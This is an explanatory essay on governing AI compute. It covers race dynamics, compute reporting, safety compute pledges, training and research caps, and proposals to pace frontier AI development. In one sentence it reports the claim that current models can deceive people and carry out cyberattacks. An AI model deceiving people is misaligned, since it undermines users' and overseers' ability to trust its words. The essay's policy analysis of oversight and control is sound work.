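Whoever allocates compute also has to decide how much of it may go to improving AI. AI companies make that choice today, and competition may push each of them to devote more compute to self-improvement than it would if the others held back.

### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each have a block of chips that serves customers and tests models for safety. Each considers moving its block to automated AI research. Both start with 10 points. A company that moves its chips loses 1 point because it gives up revenue and safety testing. If only one company moves, it gains a lead worth 3 points, and its rival loses 3. Each move also makes AI development harder to control, so both companies lose 1 point for every move.

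| | B keeps its chips where they are | B moves its chips |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its chips where they are** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 11 |
| **A moves its chips** | A 11, B 6 | A 7, B 7 |

A does better by moving, whether or not B moves. It gets 11 points instead of 10 if B stays, and 7 instead of 6 if B moves. The same is true of B, so both move and end up with 7 points each, although both would prefer the 10 they started with.

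Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies, whose employees have said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

The result depends on the payoffs. A company moves its chips only if the lead is worth more than the 2 points it loses by moving them. If a shortage of data or good judgement reduced the lead's value to 1 point, neither company would move. If better AI were worth an extra 4 points to the company that built it, both would get 11 by racing and would be glad to race. The table covers only the two companies, so the public might still lose.

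The table also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they choose every year and B moves its chips, A can respond by moving its own the next year. B then gains 1 point in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so it has good reason to hold back. But this works only if A can find out how B uses its chips.

Companies may also care about their reputations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks without an agreement from its rivals, which one would not expect from the table. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can lead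 by example, and that this encourages others to race.

### Why governments can control compute

Much of the case for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that four properties make compute easier to control than data or algorithms. It is detectable, since a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a supplier can refuse to provide chips, whereas people can copy an algorithm endlessly. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and operations. Its production is concentrated, since so few companies can make advanced chips that a government can influence the whole supply by regulating a handful of firms.

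Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use control over compute to change the overall pace of AI progress, among other things. They disagree among themselves about which of these uses are desirable, and they warn that better algorithms could weaken this control.

The chip supply chain is still highly concentrated, but companies now use more of their chips to run AI agents that do research. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are serving customers or improving the next model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a government that monitored only training runs would have missed it.

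Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, have had access to new Claude models similar to the access Anthropic's own staff have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If evaluators like these could also see computing records, they could check what the chips are being used for.

### Reporting how much compute goes to automated research

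*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and with what effects. One is how a company divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. Another is the share of all research spending that goes to compute.

A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a compute share of 75%. If it spends $18 billion on compute the next year and its other costs stay the same, the share rises to 90%. The share may have risen because AI agents took over more of the work, but a larger training run or more expensive chips would also raise it. The breakdown of compute spending would help to distinguish these causes.

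Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting of both figures, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Companies already track their compute closely for budgeting, so most of the extra work would be sorting jobs into categories, which software could help with. Sarma and colleagues also note that no company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

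Companies will object that the figures reveal their strategy. Many stopped publishing the compute behind their pretraining runs in 2024, and Anthropic has argued that details of its acceleration could help others go faster. Confidential reporting mostly answers this objection, provided governments can keep the figures secret. Reporting only an industry-wide total would be even safer, but one company couldn't use it to check whether another had moved its chips, so it would do little to end the race.

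Verification is harder. A company that expects regulation has a reason to understate how much research it has automated, and an agent doing research can look much like an agent working for a customer. The figures would also arrive late, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, the figures measure automation that has already happened. They add that removing the last human bottleneck might barely change the figures even if it made research much faster.

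### A reserved share for safety

A company could also promise a fixed share of its compute to safety research, which otherwise has to compete for chips with work that brings in revenue. The best-known attempt failed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team called Superalignment 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that it got far less compute than promised. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it, less than a year after announcing it.

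Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it published neither its total compute nor the team's allocation. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company with 100 chips sets aside 20 of them and its total number of chips then triples every year, those 20 are less than 1% of the total after three years. A useful pledge would apply to a company's current compute each year and let an outside auditor see the records.

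Even then, the company would have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, so the company could meet its target by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

A fixed share of compute may not preserve a fixed balance of results either. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than other research because safety is harder to measure. Suppose a company gives safety research 20 units of compute and capabilities research 80, and AI then doubles the output of each unit spent on safety and quadruples the output of each unit spent on capabilities. Capabilities research would go from producing four times as much as safety research to producing eight times as much. To restore the old balance, the company would have to raise safety's share of compute from a fifth to a third.

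Extra compute helps safety research only if researchers can use it. In an Anthropic project, Claude agents closed most of the gap on a safety problem using $18,000 of compute, so that problem, at least, didn't need a large reserve. Safety research that has to test the largest models would need far more.

IFP, a think tank, proposes a more flexible approach. It would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. Companies would presumably resist this less than leaving chips idle, because serving customers earns money. However, a company could spend that money on more chips and later return to automated research with a larger stock.

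### Caps on training and research

A training cap would forbid any training run above a certain number of operations. A research cap would limit the total compute a company could use in a year to run experiments and AI researchers.

Sastry and colleagues describe, without endorsing, one way to enforce a training cap through hardware. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If manufacturers limited the speed or number of connections between chips, a company could still use them in small groups but couldn't easily combine them for a huge training run. This would do much less to limit automated research, because automated researchers and many experiments can run on small groups of chips.

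Better algorithms gradually weaken a fixed cap on training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and the government caps training runs at 10²⁵. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, in two years the capability will need a ninth as much compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and a few weeks later developers will be able to reach it without exceeding the cap.

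The margin would disappear sooner if efficiency grew faster. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Amodei has said that individual companies achieve roughly a fourfold gain each year with people directing the research. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about 20 months. At the highest published estimate, a tenfold gain each year, it would last one year.

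The government could lower the cap by two thirds every year to keep up with efficiency gains, but enforcement would get harder. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If efficiency tripled every year, after four years a run with the same capability would cost less than $2 million. Far more organisations could afford that, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding it, because the properties that make compute governable apply best to very large projects.

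A cap on research compute works differently because it limits how fast algorithms improve. Whether it weakens over time depends on how much research a company can do with the same chips. The table compares three possibilities, all starting with efficiency growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Research compute | Operations the capability needs after two years | Time until it fits under a training cap of 10²⁵ |
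|---|---|---|
| uncapped; efficiency keeps tripling every year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| capped; experiments are the only input to research | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 years |
| capped; AI researchers multiply as algorithms improve | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |

The middle row follows the compute view and assumes each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the last. The research cap then increasingly slows progress, and the training cap lasts about four times as long. The last row follows the software view, with a return to research of 1.2, so progress speeds up despite the research cap. The value of a research cap therefore depends heavily on whether labour can replace experiments, which existing estimates don't settle.

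A training cap may stay effective for longer than the table suggests if the best algorithms show their advantage only in larger and larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. But it would leave most research untouched, because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024. If a cap had stopped those runs completely and OpenAI had moved the chips to other research, that research would have gained only about 11% more compute, which is a smaller problem than the nine tenths the cap wouldn't have covered.

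A research cap would cover this, but it would need much closer inspection because research consists of thousands of smaller jobs, whereas one large training run occupies a cluster for months. A company could also let a friendly customer do the research and count the compute as sales. Chip counts alone wouldn't reveal this, so a research cap would need reporting and inspectors in place first.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would limit compute for medicine and tutoring as well as for self-improvement.

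### An internationally agreed pace

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former leader of the Superalignment team (Willison, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

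In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing to slow the growth of AI capabilities in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

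The second step faces a legal problem. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. His November essay therefore outlines a law. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes its central idea, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

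Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day limit of this kind. It exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so for two weeks the company in effect reserves its newest AI researchers for safety work.

The waiting period limits which models can do research, but not how many chips they use. Better algorithms don't weaken it the way they weaken a training cap. If each generation of models helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, no matter how efficient the software becomes. Anthropic's 14-day version allows up to 26, so it would hardly matter unless development became much faster.

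A company could still use its older models for research during the wait, and each new generation could be a bigger improvement than the last. The company could also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would make a model "much more capable". An agency would need good tests to prevent this.

Elon Musk doubted that research would slow but suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so could speed up self-improvement, because a company that releases fewer products and serves fewer customers has more chips for research.

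Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan is too strict or too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. In Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the plan gives officials enormous power without explaining who would control them, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slowdown and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

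### What slowing down would cost

The strongest practical objection to slowing down is that another country might not do the same. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose its companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue as before. After 18 months, the Chinese companies have caught up, and the American companies have made nine months of progress. The slowdown has gained nine months, which equals the original lead but is less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

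The lead might last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei also supports restricting chip exports and better protecting models against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could preserve the lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. China's Global Times called his September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep the technology under American control, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown in September, and he can veto any bill Congress passes.

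An agreement would also need ways to detect cheating. Each country would have to know how much compute the other had and how much of it went to self-improvement. Total compute is easier to check from outside, through chip sales and power use. Checking how it is used would probably require inspectors in the other country's companies, and neither government has offered to allow them. Limits on large training runs would be easier to verify than limits on research, though they would do less to slow self-improvement.

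Slowing down also delays benefits, which IFP says include economic growth, new technologies and cures for disease. Amodei makes the same point with the example of his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a strict cap on chips could also financially hurt many people who don't use AI.

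Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 100 years, and a disaster at the start would destroy all of them. Delaying AI by one year gives up one hundredth of the benefits, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point. If people count only the next 20 years, the chance has to fall by up to five points. Someone who is seriously ill now may reasonably count far fewer years.

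Limits on self-improvement needn't delay every benefit of AI, though the calculation assumes that a slowdown would. If a company moved chips from automated research to serving customers, as IFP proposes, future cures might come later, but doctors, teachers and scientists could use more of the AI that already exists.
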